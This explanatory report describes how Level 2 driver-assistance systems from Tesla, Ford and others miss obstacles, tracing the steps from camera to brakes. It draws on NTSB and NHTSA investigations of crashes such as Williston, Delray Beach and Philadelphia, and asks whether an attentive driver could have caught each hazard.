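# Missed obstacles in driver-assistance systems, and whether a driver can catch them

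## What does a driver-assistance system do, and what does it leave to the driver?

A driver-assistance system steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over at any moment. Examples include Ford's BlueCruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Most carmakers now offer such a system on at least some of their models, according to *Advanced driver assistance*, Mueller's overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund.

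All driver-assistance systems can miss obstacles. Cars under their control have run at speed into stopped vehicles, barriers and debris, and in 2016 one hit the side of a white truck trailer near Williston, Florida. Often the driver got no warning. These systems rely on the driver to notice the obstacle anyway. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the car does by itself and on where, between the camera and the brakes, the system can miss an obstacle.

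### Cruise control, steering and emergency braking

The system has two functions. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver set, slows to keep a gap behind a slower vehicle, and speeds up again once the lane is clear. Lane centring finds the lane markings with a camera and steers continuously to keep the car between them.

Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, stays idle on almost every trip and brakes hard when it calculates that a collision ahead is imminent. *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a consumer guide from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes two versions. One adds force when the driver brakes too gently, and the other brakes when the driver does not brake at all.

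The evidence for emergency braking is much stronger than the evidence for combined steering and speed control. Mueller cites an IIHS study in which collision warning plus automatic braking halved rear-end crashes. IIHS found that systems that also steer did not reduce police-reported crashes beyond what cars with ordinary crash-avoidance features already achieve.

On many cars, cruise control and emergency braking share sensors, so emergency braking may not catch an obstacle that cruise control misses. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), which opened the second stage of a defect investigation, states that Ford's cruise control and emergency braking both use a combination of camera and radar to detect and classify objects. If neither sensor picks up an obstacle, both functions miss it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles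 Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) states that drivers can also switch emergency braking off until the next time they start the car, and BlueCruise will still engage.

### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, defines the usual vocabulary in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. A level applies to the feature in use at the time, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a motorway and Level 0 in a side street. Emergency braking does not raise a car's level, because it intervenes only for a moment. Level 5, which would work on any road a human can drive, does not exist yet.

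| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver, with or without an alert |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver, with or without an alert |
| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | System | The person in the driver's seat, after a request |
| 4 | Does all the driving under set conditions | System | System, which can bring the car to a safe stop |

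At Level 2, the driver is still responsible for seeing and recognising what is on the road and making sure the car reacts. The car does some of this too, but SAE International states that there are events a Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to. Its definition of "system failure" excludes temporary lapses caused by the design limits of a Level 1 or Level 2 feature. By this definition, a Level 2 car that drives into an obstacle its software was never able to recognise has not failed, though safety researchers use the word more broadly.

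SAE International also separates monitoring from being receptive to an alarm. A person can hear a telephone ring without having been watching it. Being receptive is enough at Level 3, where the system must ask for help early enough for someone to respond. At Level 2, the driver must monitor both the road and the car's behaviour without waiting for an alert. A driver who fails to do this still has the role of driver. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page chart, summarises Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride".

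Nearly every system that a private buyer can get in 2026 is Level 2 or below. The sources disagree about whether buyers can also get Level 3. Mueller names Mercedes-Benz as the first carmaker to offer it to American consumers, in the 2024 model year, and *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, adds that the Mercedes-Benz system is allowed to operate only on certain roads in California and Nevada. But NHTSA's consumer guide says that nobody can buy a car with Level 3 technology. Level 4 is available to the public only as a service, such as Waymo's driverless taxis.

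The American Automobile Association's *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025) tested Level 2 systems and found that they frequently met situations in which the driver had to intervene. The association asked manufacturers to improve how the systems respond to vehicles that cut in and how they keep the car centred in its lane.

### What the sensors measure

A camera records a grid of brightness and colour values many times a second, and the software has to work out from these values what an object is and how far away it is. Of the usual sensors, only cameras can read lane markings, brake lights and signs in colour, but they need enough light and contrast.

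Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo to measure the distance to an object. The shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed at which the object is approaching. Radar works equally well in the dark and is little affected by fog. But it shows shape only coarsely, and speed does not distinguish a stopped vehicle from a road sign or a bridge, because all three approach a moving car at the car's own speed.

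Lidar (light detection and ranging) measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, much as radar uses radio waves. Many thousands of these measurements form a three-dimensional cloud of points, which shows an object's shape and position before any software has recognised what it is. Heavy rain and fog scatter the laser light.

Most driver-assistance systems combine cameras with radar, according to the trade outlet Automotive Dive. The Fords that the NTSB examined had a forward-facing camera at the top of the windscreen, a mid-range radar in the middle of the front bumper, four short-range radars at the corners, and a detailed map of the motorways where hands-free driving is possible. A second camera, on the steering column, tracked the driver's gaze. Tesla's current cars rely on cameras for driving, a choice that engineers still dispute. Waymo's taxis have lidar as well as cameras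 and radar.

### One obstacle, from lens to brakes

At night on 3 March 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a car that had stopped in the left lane of a motorway in Philadelphia. The Ford was travelling at about 72 mph, and two people died. The NTSB recovered a log from the Ford that covers the last two seconds before impact in steps of a fifth of a second, so one can see where in the software the obstacle was absent.

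The system first captures an image. Glare, dirt, fog or darkness can hide an obstacle at this step by leaving its pixels hardly different from those around it. In Philadelphia, the image did contain the stopped car. A small picture the Ford saved one second before the crash shows a vehicle roughly 100 feet ahead in the Ford's lane.

In the next step, detection, a neural network trained on many labelled pictures searches each frame for the kinds of object it has learned. For each candidate, it outputs a box, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a score for how well the pixels fit that class. The software discards candidates that score below a cut-off. An unfamiliar kind of object, or a familiar one in an odd position, may get no box or too low a score, and the later steps then treat that piece of road as empty.

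Tracking links the boxes from successive frames into one object with a history, which gives the object's direction and speed. This keeps the car from reacting to a flicker in a single frame, but it adds a short delay, and a track can break when the boxes stop matching. According to Land Line's account of NHTSA's investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, in several crashes the feature lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

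The software must also determine each object's distance and lane. Radar measures distance directly, but a camera-only system has to estimate it from the object's apparent size, its position in the image and how both change over time. An error can lead the software to place a stopped car too far away, or in a neighbouring lane where it wouldn't block the route.

The Ford's log shows the merged camera and radar data from this stage. Two seconds before impact, it lists one moving vehicle, 71 metres ahead and well to the right, presumably the Toyota that was passing in the centre lane. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, it lists no vehicle. The stopped car first appears 0.4 seconds before impact, 15 metres away, with a detection confidence of 0 on a scale that runs to 5.

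The planning software uses the list of objects and lane lines to compute a path and a speed for the next few seconds. If an obstacle is not on the list, the path can run straight through it. The software can also ignore an obstacle that is on the list, because designers write rules about which detections the car may act on.

Emergency braking comes last, and Ford's needed a confidence of 5 before it would act. By then it could have done little anyway. Even very hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, would have slowed the Ford only from 72 mph to about 63 mph over those 15 metres, and a full stop would have taken about 64 metres. Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of camera-and-radar emergency braking to reach the confidence it needs to act when a stationary vehicle, high speed and darkness are combined.

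Not every system has such distinct steps. Tesla now trains large networks that do most of the processing between camera images and steering and speed, which makes it harder to tell where the system missed an obstacle.

### Missed, ignored or overridden

Perception is the part of the software that turns sensor data into a list or map of objects. A missed detection occurs when perception does not report a real object. In Philadelphia, it did not report the stopped car until far too late for the detection to help. A false alarm occurs when perception reports an object that does not exist or is not an obstacle, such as a sign above the road. Lowering the cut-off for detection scores reduces missed detections, but it also makes the car brake for more shadows and bridges. Raising the cut-off reduces these false alarms but causes the system to miss more real vehicles. Designers cannot simply choose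 the most sensitive setting, because braking suddenly for nothing is dangerous when someone is following closely.

Researchers call it a silent failure when the car keeps driving towards a hazard without warning the driver or asking them to take over. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), a driving-simulator study, distinguishes two forms, which can occur together: the system does not detect the hazard, or its planned path conflicts with the hazard. Wang and colleagues think silent failures are probably more common at Level 2 than failures in which the car asks the driver to take over, though they give no count. In a silent failure, the takeover, when the driver brakes or steers in place of the system, depends entirely on what the driver has noticed.

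Above a certain speed, Ford's cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle (one the sensors have never registered as moving), even if perception reports it correctly. NHTSA gives the threshold as 62 mph and the NTSB as 65. Ford attributed the rule to the risk of false alarms at long range, where signs, overpasses and bridge supports can be mistaken for stopped cars. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system, but the NTSB found no statement in it that the car will not slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph. In Philadelphia the Ford was above both thresholds, so its cruise control would have held its speed even after a perfect detection. On a screen that draws the vehicles perception reports, an ignored vehicle appears in its proper place even though the car does not brake for it, whereas a missed vehicle does not appear at all.

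Drivers can also override the system. Pressing the accelerator overrides cruise control's braking, and on the Ford either the accelerator or the steering wheel can override emergency braking. A crash after an override may involve no perception error. The Philadelphia log has a separate field for overrides, and it contains none before impact. The NTSB still places most of the blame on the driver, naming alcohol impairment and probable phone use as causes. To a witness, an override can look the same as a crash in which the system missed the object, or detected it but did not brake for it, because in each case the car hits the obstacle without slowing down. Only recorded data can distinguish these cases, and as of the NTSB's report in March 2026, no US federal rule required carmakers to record how a partial automation system was behaving before a crash.

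## Why did cars on Autopilot drive into white trucks?

In two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, a Tesla running Autopilot, one of the company's driver-assistance systems, drove under the side of a truck trailer without braking. In 2020 another Tesla hit an overturned white truck in Taiwan, and the driver said he was using Autopilot. Tesla's first public account of the 2016 crash emphasized the trailer's white side. The data investigators recovered from the Florida crashes fit a different explanation better. Engineers had designed emergency braking to avoid hitting the back of a vehicle ahead, but these cars were approaching the side of a trailer crossing the road.

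### Williston, Florida, 7 May 2016

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) gives the fullest account of the first crash. At 4:36 p.m., a Tesla Model S was heading east on US Highway 27A, a four-lane road with a wide median and ordinary junctions. An oncoming truck turned left across the car's lanes. The car hit the right side of the trailer at 74 mph, 9 mph over the speed limit, and passed underneath. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver. The car travelled another 910 feet (277 metres).

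Neither the car nor the driver braked. The car's log contains no sign that the system identified the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. Collision warning and emergency braking were switched on, but neither activated. The driver's last recorded action was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before impact.

The trip had lasted 41 minutes, 37 of them on Autopilot. To check whether the driver was engaged, the car measured the small turning force that hands exert on the steering wheel. In those 37 minutes it registered his hands seven times, for 25 seconds in total. Seven times, it displayed a message telling him to hold the wheel, and six of those times it went on to sound a chime. It never sounded a second, louder chime. Autopilot once stayed on for nearly six minutes without registering his hands.

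Nobody knows what he was doing instead. Fortune (2016) reported early evidence that he might have been watching a film. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018) describes a laptop in the car and an adjustable laptop mount at the front passenger seat. But investigators found no DVD player or discs, and they reached no conclusion.

He had time to react. In *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the report that closed its defect investigation, NHTSA concluded that the truck should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds before impact. At 74 mph a car covers 33 metres per second, so he was about 230 metres away seven seconds before impact. A driver who took two seconds to react and then braked hard, at 8 metres per second squared, would have stopped in about 135 metres.

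NHTSA's investigators measured the sight lines with a similar car and a heavy truck (Herrera, 2018, *Special Crash Investigations Program*). The road passes over a low crest 740 feet (226 metres) before the junction, or 6.8 seconds at 74 mph. A driver could see the top of the truck from 1,417 feet and all of it from 961 feet (293 metres), nearly nine seconds away at that speed. The NTSB calculated from road plans and standard eye heights that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other.

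These figures are for how long the truck was in view, which was longer than it blocked the lane. For some of those seconds, an attentive driver would have seen a truck waiting in the median or starting to turn. A witness driving behind the truck couldn't tell whether it had stopped before turning, but he saw the Tesla come over the crest before the turn began and thought the car would need to slow down.

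### Delray Beach, Florida, 1 March 2019

Nearly three years later, a second Tesla driver died in much the same way. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, a truck leaving a farm at 6:17 a.m. slowed at a stop sign but did not stop, then crossed US Highway 441 at about 11 mph. A Tesla Model 3 hit the left side of the trailer at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone. The trailer again sheared off the car's roof. The data show no braking or steering by the driver or the car.

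This driver turned on cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact and lane centring 2.4 seconds later, so the full Autopilot system was running for only the last 9.9 seconds, or about 305 metres. For the last 7.7 seconds the car detected no hands on the wheel. It gave no warning because, at 69 mph, the first hands-off alert would have come only after about 25 seconds.

He had less time than the driver at Williston. Footage from the farm's security cameras shows that the truck started to cross only after another car passed in front of it about four seconds before the crash. The Tesla covered about 123 metres in those four seconds. With a two-second reaction and the same hard braking, it would have needed about 121 metres to stop, so he could only just have stopped in time. But the rest of the trailer needed only about two more seconds to clear the lane, so braking somewhat late might also have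 been enough. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action.

Tesla told the NTSB that the camera software "did not consistently detect and track the truck" as an object or threat, and that no camera detection ever matched the radar data. Emergency braking required such a match. The car's forward camera had recorded the truck crossing, so the software missed something that was in the image. The failure was also silent, since the driver got no collision warning.

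### An overturned truck in Taiwan, 1 June 2020

The evidence from Taiwan is thinner and consists of press reports, traffic-camera footage and a preliminary police account. According to Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020), a delivery truck overturned on National Highway 1 at 6:35 in the morning, and a Tesla hit it nine minutes later. The truck's driver was standing on the road and had to jump out of the way. Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020) reports that the truck was white and that another vehicle slowed and drove around it.

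The Tesla, a Model 3, ran into the truck's roof in daylight and clear weather. Gizmodo Australia's *Tesla Model 3 Drives Straight Into Overturned Truck* (2020) says the video appears to show one attempt to brake just before impact. Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck* reports that the driver told police the car was on Autopilot at about 110 km/h and that he braked as soon as he saw the truck. Both drivers escaped unhurt. Only the driver's word supports the claims that Autopilot was on and that he, rather than the car, applied the brakes.

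### Was it the colour?

The colour explanation comes from Tesla's blog post of 30 June 2016 about the Williston crash. Its central claim, quoted in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, was that both car and driver had missed "the white side of the tractor-trailer against a brightly lit sky". A longer quotation in Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, shows that the company also mentioned the trailer's high ride height and its position across the road, so it did not blame colour alone.

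The camera could plausibly have missed the white trailer. Software picks out objects partly by the contrast at their edges, and a large blank panel has little contrast with an equally bright background. The afternoon sun was high and behind the car, so it lit the side of the trailer that the car was approaching.

Nobody can check what the camera recorded, though, because the images investigators recovered from the car's memory card came from an earlier, unrelated event. The NTSB does not list colour or the sky among its findings, and the witness said that sun glare was not a problem. NHTSA's visibility measurements established where the truck was in the line of sight, but not how well a white trailer stood out.

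The slope of the road also counts against Tesla's account. The highway sloped down at about 2.15 per cent towards the junction. At 230 metres, a camera mounted 1.4 metres above the road would have been about 6 metres above the junction. A trailer of this kind is only about 4 metres tall, so all of it would have been below the horizon, with road and land behind it. By this rough calculation, its top rose above the horizon only in the last 120 metres, less than four seconds before impact. Any trees beyond the junction would have shortened that time further.

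The Delray Beach crash happened 27 minutes before sunrise, when the sky was not yet bright, at an intersection with no artificial lighting nearby. The trailer had amber marker lights and a strip of red-and-white reflective tape along its lower edge, but the system still failed to track it consistently.

Radar does not detect colour, so white paint in bright light could hide a trailer only from the camera. At Williston, that would have been enough to prevent emergency braking, because that car also needed its camera and radar to agree before it braked. But colour mattered only if the system would have braked for a crossing trailer that was clearly visible to the camera.

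### Built for the backs of vehicles

NHTSA found that the Model S probably would not have recognized a trailer from the side. The car used Mobileye's EyeQ3 camera chip, whose software classified vehicles using a large set of images of their rears. The side of a trailer was not a "true" target in that set. The radar had a similar limit, since it was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car.

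NHTSA checked this on a test track shortly after the crash, using a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300. Both avoided a collision in most of the rear-end tests. Neither responded effectively when a realistic dummy vehicle crossed its path or turned in front of it. This is the strongest evidence against colour as the main cause, because cars from two makers failed in the same way without a white trailer or a Florida sky.

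The limitation was common to the industry. NHTSA surveyed a dozen carmakers and several large suppliers, and none reported that its emergency braking, up to the 2016 model year, was designed to brake for crossing traffic. By 2011, engineers on a research project sponsored by NHTSA had found that the systems usually recognised a crossing target very late or not at all, because it was in view so briefly before impact. They also warned that making the brakes respond to such targets could cause more unnecessary braking.

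The NTSB agreed that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. But with cruise control on, the Model S could also brake for an object it could not classify, as long as both the camera and the radar detected something in its path. In principle, then, the car did not have to recognise the trailer as a vehicle in order to brake. The surviving data do not show whether the camera, the radar or both missed the trailer. If poor contrast contributed to the crash, it probably did so by keeping the camera from detecting anything in the car's path.

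The Model 3 at Delray Beach was a newer design with eight cameras, but it had the same limitation. Tesla told the NTSB that the car's collision warning and emergency braking were not meant to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed.

None of this explains the Taiwan crash, where the truck had been lying still for nine minutes. It is more likely that the system was unfamiliar with the view of a truck's roof, or that it missed the truck because these systems generally have trouble with stationary obstacles. Without data from the car, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

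### Did the radar take the trailer for a bridge?

CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Trouble With Semi Trucks & Another Shakeup Of The Autopilot Team* (2019) claims that Autopilot does detect trucks crossing in front of the car, but that Tesla programmed it to ignore them because a computer has difficulty telling a trailer from an overpass.

This explanation is physically plausible. A trailer crossing at right angles has almost no speed along the car's direction of travel, so, like a stopped car, it can't be distinguished from a bridge by its speed on radar. The trailer's body is also high off the ground. At Delray Beach, its lower edge was 3.6 feet (1.1 metres) above the road, with open space beneath. Designers have good reason to discount echoes like these to keep the car from braking under every bridge.

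The official records neither confirm nor rule out CleanTechnica's explanation. The Williston log contains no detection of the truck, but that would be true whether the radar received no useful echo or the software discarded one. The mismatch between camera and radar at Delray Beach is just as ambiguous, because the radar may have reported an object that the camera did not confirm, or it may have reported nothing. CleanTechnica therefore states its explanation with more certainty than the evidence allows. The explanation is also compatible with NHTSA's, since discarding echoes that resemble bridges can make a system unable to brake for crossing trucks.

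### How the NTSB divided the cause

The NTSB concluded that both Florida crashes happened because the truck driver failed to give way and the car driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. It did not name the missed detection as a cause of either crash, though its Williston findings list the miss as a design limitation.

The NTSB criticised how much inattention the design allowed. In the Model S manual, Tesla said that lane centring was only for highways and limited-access roads (those that traffic joins and leaves by ramps). Yet the software let drivers use it on any road with adequate lane markings. On US Highway 27A, which had driveways and junctions, it would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph. The NTSB also judged the steering-wheel sensor a poor measure of attention, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. One board member, Christopher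 Hart, added in a separate statement that very few owners read the manual, and that the name "Autopilot" might lead people to conclude they need not pay attention at all.

After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that carmakers block the use of Level 2 systems outside the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. By the NTSB's Delray Beach report in January 2020, five other manufacturers had responded, but Tesla had not officially responded. In a separate investigation, Tesla had argued that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them.

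The NTSB was therefore harsher the second time. The stretch of highway at Delray Beach had 34 side roads and driveways within five miles. The contributing causes the NTSB named included Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that carmakers impose such restrictions. NHTSA had responded to the earlier recommendation by saying that it had no current plans to develop such a check and would act if it identified a defect.

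The evidence of overreliance is much stronger for Williston, where it covers 37 minutes of driving, than for Delray Beach, where it covers less than ten seconds. By the NTSB's reasoning, 7.7 seconds without hands on the wheel proves little about where a driver is looking, and the Delray Beach driver's wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot with her in the car. He did nothing as the truck crossed in front of him, which is better evidence that he was not watching. It doesn't show why he wasn't, and the NTSB called overreliance only the likely reason.

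### Why NHTSA found no defect

NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017, eight months before the NTSB finished its report on Williston. The investigation covered 43,781 Teslas and was limited to whether they had a safety-related defect, a narrower question than the NTSB's.

NHTSA compared the Tesla's emergency braking with that of other cars of its time and found that it performed as well as the industry's best. No one expected the system to brake for crossing traffic. The agency therefore treated the failure at Williston as a known limit of the technology. Its crash investigators found no sign that anything in the car had malfunctioned.

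The driver's inattention was a harder question. Under US case law, a risk from misuse can count as a defect if the misuse is foreseeable and the risk is unreasonable. NHTSA accepted that distractions of more than seven seconds were "uncommon, but foreseeable", that drivers do not always read their manuals, and that manufacturers must design with inattentive drivers in mind. It then ordered Tesla to explain what kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered that a driver might stop paying attention or fall asleep, and NHTSA concluded that the company's safeguards appeared to address the unreasonable part of the risk. These included written warnings, the steering-wheel sensor and a September 2016 change that disabled Autopilot for the rest of a trip if the driver failed to respond to the alerts.

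NHTSA also reported that airbag-deployment crashes per mile driven fell by almost 40 per cent after Tesla installed lane centring. This figure is weak support for Autopilot because it compares all miles driven before installation with all those driven afterwards, whether or not the driver was using the system.

The agency added that it was not ruling out a defect by closing the case. The crash at Delray Beach then exposed a weakness in the safeguards the agency had accepted. By 2019 Tesla had made its hands-off alerts more frequent, but at 69 mph a driver could still let go of the wheel for about 25 seconds before the first alert. In that time the car would travel more than 770 metres. At Delray Beach, the truck began to cross the road no more than about four seconds before the car hit it.

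## What else have these systems failed to see, and how often does it happen?

Cars using driver-assistance systems have also hit a motorway barrier, parked emergency vehicles and cars stopped in a traffic lane. For Tesla alone, NHTSA has identified 211 crashes in which a car on Autopilot hit something in its path. Nobody knows how many obstacles these systems miss per mile, because crash records leave out every miss that a driver caught in time and seldom show what the software detected.

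### A barrier in Mountain View, California

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot was heading south on US Highway 101, where the far-left lane splits off as an exit. A paved wedge called a gore, which traffic should not enter, separates the two routes. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes how the car moved left into the gore and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver died. A crash cushion in front of the barrier should have absorbed part of the impact, but it was already damaged and no longer worked.

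According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported by Fortune (2018), the Tesla was following another vehicle at about 65 mph eight seconds before impact. A second later it began to steer left. Four seconds before impact it was no longer following anything, and in the last three seconds it sped up from 62 to 70.8 mph, towards the 75 mph the driver had set.

The software therefore seems to have steered into the gore as if it were a lane and failed to treat the barrier as an obstacle. A photograph in the NTSB's report, taken on a drive past the site after the crash, shows a faded lane marking, which may help to explain why the car steered into the gore.

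The car gave the driver two visual alerts and one audible alert to put his hands on the wheel, but all three came more than 15 minutes before the crash. The preliminary findings include no alert in the final moments.

The NTSB had not named the missed trailer as a cause of the crashes at Williston and Delray Beach. This time it included the system's behaviour in the probable cause, stating that Autopilot steered the car into the gore "due to system limitations". The probable cause also included the driver's failure to respond, which the NTSB attributed to overreliance on Autopilot and probably to a game on his phone.

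### Parked emergency vehicles

In January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a fire truck in Culver City, California. Similar crashes followed, and in August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas on Autopilot that had struck emergency vehicles attending earlier collisions, according to NHTSA's *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*. The agency later upgraded the investigation to a fuller engineering analysis, EA22-002.

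Fortune (2022) reported that emergency braking slowed the car in about half of the cases. Those cars must have detected something, but too late to avoid a crash. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to do much. Where video was available, NHTSA judged that drivers should have seen the emergency vehicle about eight seconds before impact on average. Many had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla requires, but still did not react.

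The investigation then widened to all kinds of crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA set aside 377 because another driver was at fault, the evidence was unclear, or Autopilot was unrelated to the crash or not fully engaged. Of the remaining 579, the largest group was 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Fourteen people died in these crashes.

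For 109 of them, NHTSA had enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

A driver who sees an obstacle five seconds before reaching it can usually stop in time. At 70 mph, a car travels about 156 metres in five seconds and needs about 124 metres to stop, assuming a two-second reaction and hard braking. Yet in 82 per cent of the 135 crashes for which NHTSA could determine the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

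One of the fatal crashes closely resembled the one at Williston. In July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed near Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a truck turning across its path. In March of that year, another Model Y had seriously injured a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have seen both hazards, avoided the truck, and at least reduced the harm to the child.

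The 211 crashes include some in which Autopilot did not detect an obstacle and others in which it planned a bad path, but NHTSA did not publish a separate count for each. The agency focused more on the drivers. In 2017 it had accepted Tesla's safeguards against inattention, but this time it found a safety defect because there was a pattern of crashes that attentive drivers would have avoided. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that drivers could use very freely.

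Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot in December 2023 because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to keep drivers supervising. NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation the following April and opened another to find out whether the recall had worked. The recall did not address what the cameras could miss. NHTSA later investigated part of that question in EA26002, which covers crashes in low visibility.

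### Stopped cars and Ford's BlueCruise

About a week before the Philadelphia crash, another Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. It was 9:48 p.m. and the Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph. According to the NTSB, the road was lit, at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on, and a driver could have seen the Honda from 1,300 feet (396 metres), or about 12 seconds, away. The driver of a car ahead of the Ford had changed lanes and avoided the Honda.

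The Ford's driver was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds before impact, he looked at the road for about a second at most. The car had alerted him to look back at the road 29 and 8 seconds before impact, but it did so because of his gaze, not because of the Honda. He did not recall any alert.

It is unclear what the car detected, because the module that should have stored its detections, camera images and collision warnings saved nothing from this crash. Data from another module show that emergency braking was switched on but that the car never requested it. The sensors may have missed the Honda entirely or detected it with too little confidence to trigger emergency braking. Cruise control would not have helped in either case, because Ford had designed it not to slow for stationary vehicles at that speed. The NTSB named the system's inability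 to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing cause.

The Philadelphia crash was better recorded, and the NTSB's analysis explains why the Ford's software had so little time. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford in the left lane swerved around the stopped cars. The moving vehicle recorded in the Ford's log two seconds before impact was probably this Genesis, rather than the Toyota passing in the centre lane. The Genesis may have blocked the Ford's view of the stopped cars until it swerved, but the log is too short to show when that was.

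The Ford's speed also reduced the time available. The road curved, and the NTSB calculated that the stopped car came into view at least 524 feet (160 metres) ahead. That gave a driver about five seconds at the Ford's 71 mph, compared with 7.9 seconds at the 45 mph roadworks limit.

The Ford requested a collision warning only in the last fifth of a second before the crash, and nobody knows whether the driver received it. The forward camera never reported a threat, so the NTSB thinks the late detection came from the radar alone. Carmakers may delay or prevent emergency braking when only the radar has detected a stationary object, so that cars don't brake for bridges.

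The NTSB concluded that both crashes were probably beyond what Ford's collision warning and emergency braking could handle. In a CNN report carried by KTVZ, a Ford spokesperson noted that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Both statements can be true, since a design limit is not an equipment failure. In a Reuters report on the NTSB's findings, Shepardson wrote that NHTSA had three investigations into BlueCruise pending.

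### Key Largo: detected, but not acted on?

A crash near Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 may have involved a different kind of failure. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged when the car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured Dillon Angulo. Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025) gives the speed as more than 50 mph, while Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* gives it as around 60 mph. McGee told police that he had dropped his phone and looked down.

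The lawsuit that followed, Benavides v. Tesla, alleges that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but gave McGee no warning and never engaged its emergency brakes. CarComplaints quotes these allegations in its article *Benavides v. Tesla*. If they are correct, the car's perception system worked, and the failure came later, in the planning software. A driver who saw the Tahoe on a screen might have assumed that the car would stop.

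Tesla denied that Autopilot had anything to do with the crash and blamed a distracted driver, as Fortune (2025) reported. It also argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, in which case the car could have detected the Tahoe and still not slowed down.

In August 2025 a jury held Tesla partly liable. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports that McGee admitted he had been distracted, but that Tesla's share still came to $42.5 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. In earlier cases Tesla had successfully put the full blame on the driver. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla said it would appeal, and the tracking website Tesla on Trial lists the judgment as appealed.

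The verdict is weak evidence about what the camera detected, because a jury can hold a carmaker liable for how it designed or marketed a system. The car's data were also in dispute, and Insurance Journal mentions reports suggesting that Tesla had deleted some of the data from the moments before the crash.

### When the driver has overridden the system

In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and first reports blamed Full Self-Driving. The following month, Campbell (2026) reported in the Engadget article *NTSB Investigators Confirm Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving System In Fatal Crash* that the driver had overridden the system. NHTSA was also investigating the crash. The case is a good reason not to count a crash as a missed detection until investigators have read the car's data.

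Drivers can also override a system without realising it, and the resulting crash can look like a missed obstacle. In its review of Autopilot crashes, NHTSA found 111 in which the driver appeared to have turned the wheel just enough to switch off the automatic steering while cruise control stayed on. The car then drifted out of its lane. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

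### What track tests measure

Testing on a track avoids most of these difficulties. Engineers know what is in front of the car, and they can repeat a test until they have a meaningful pass rate. But the result applies only to the objects, speeds and light they tested, and most tests have been run at low speed.

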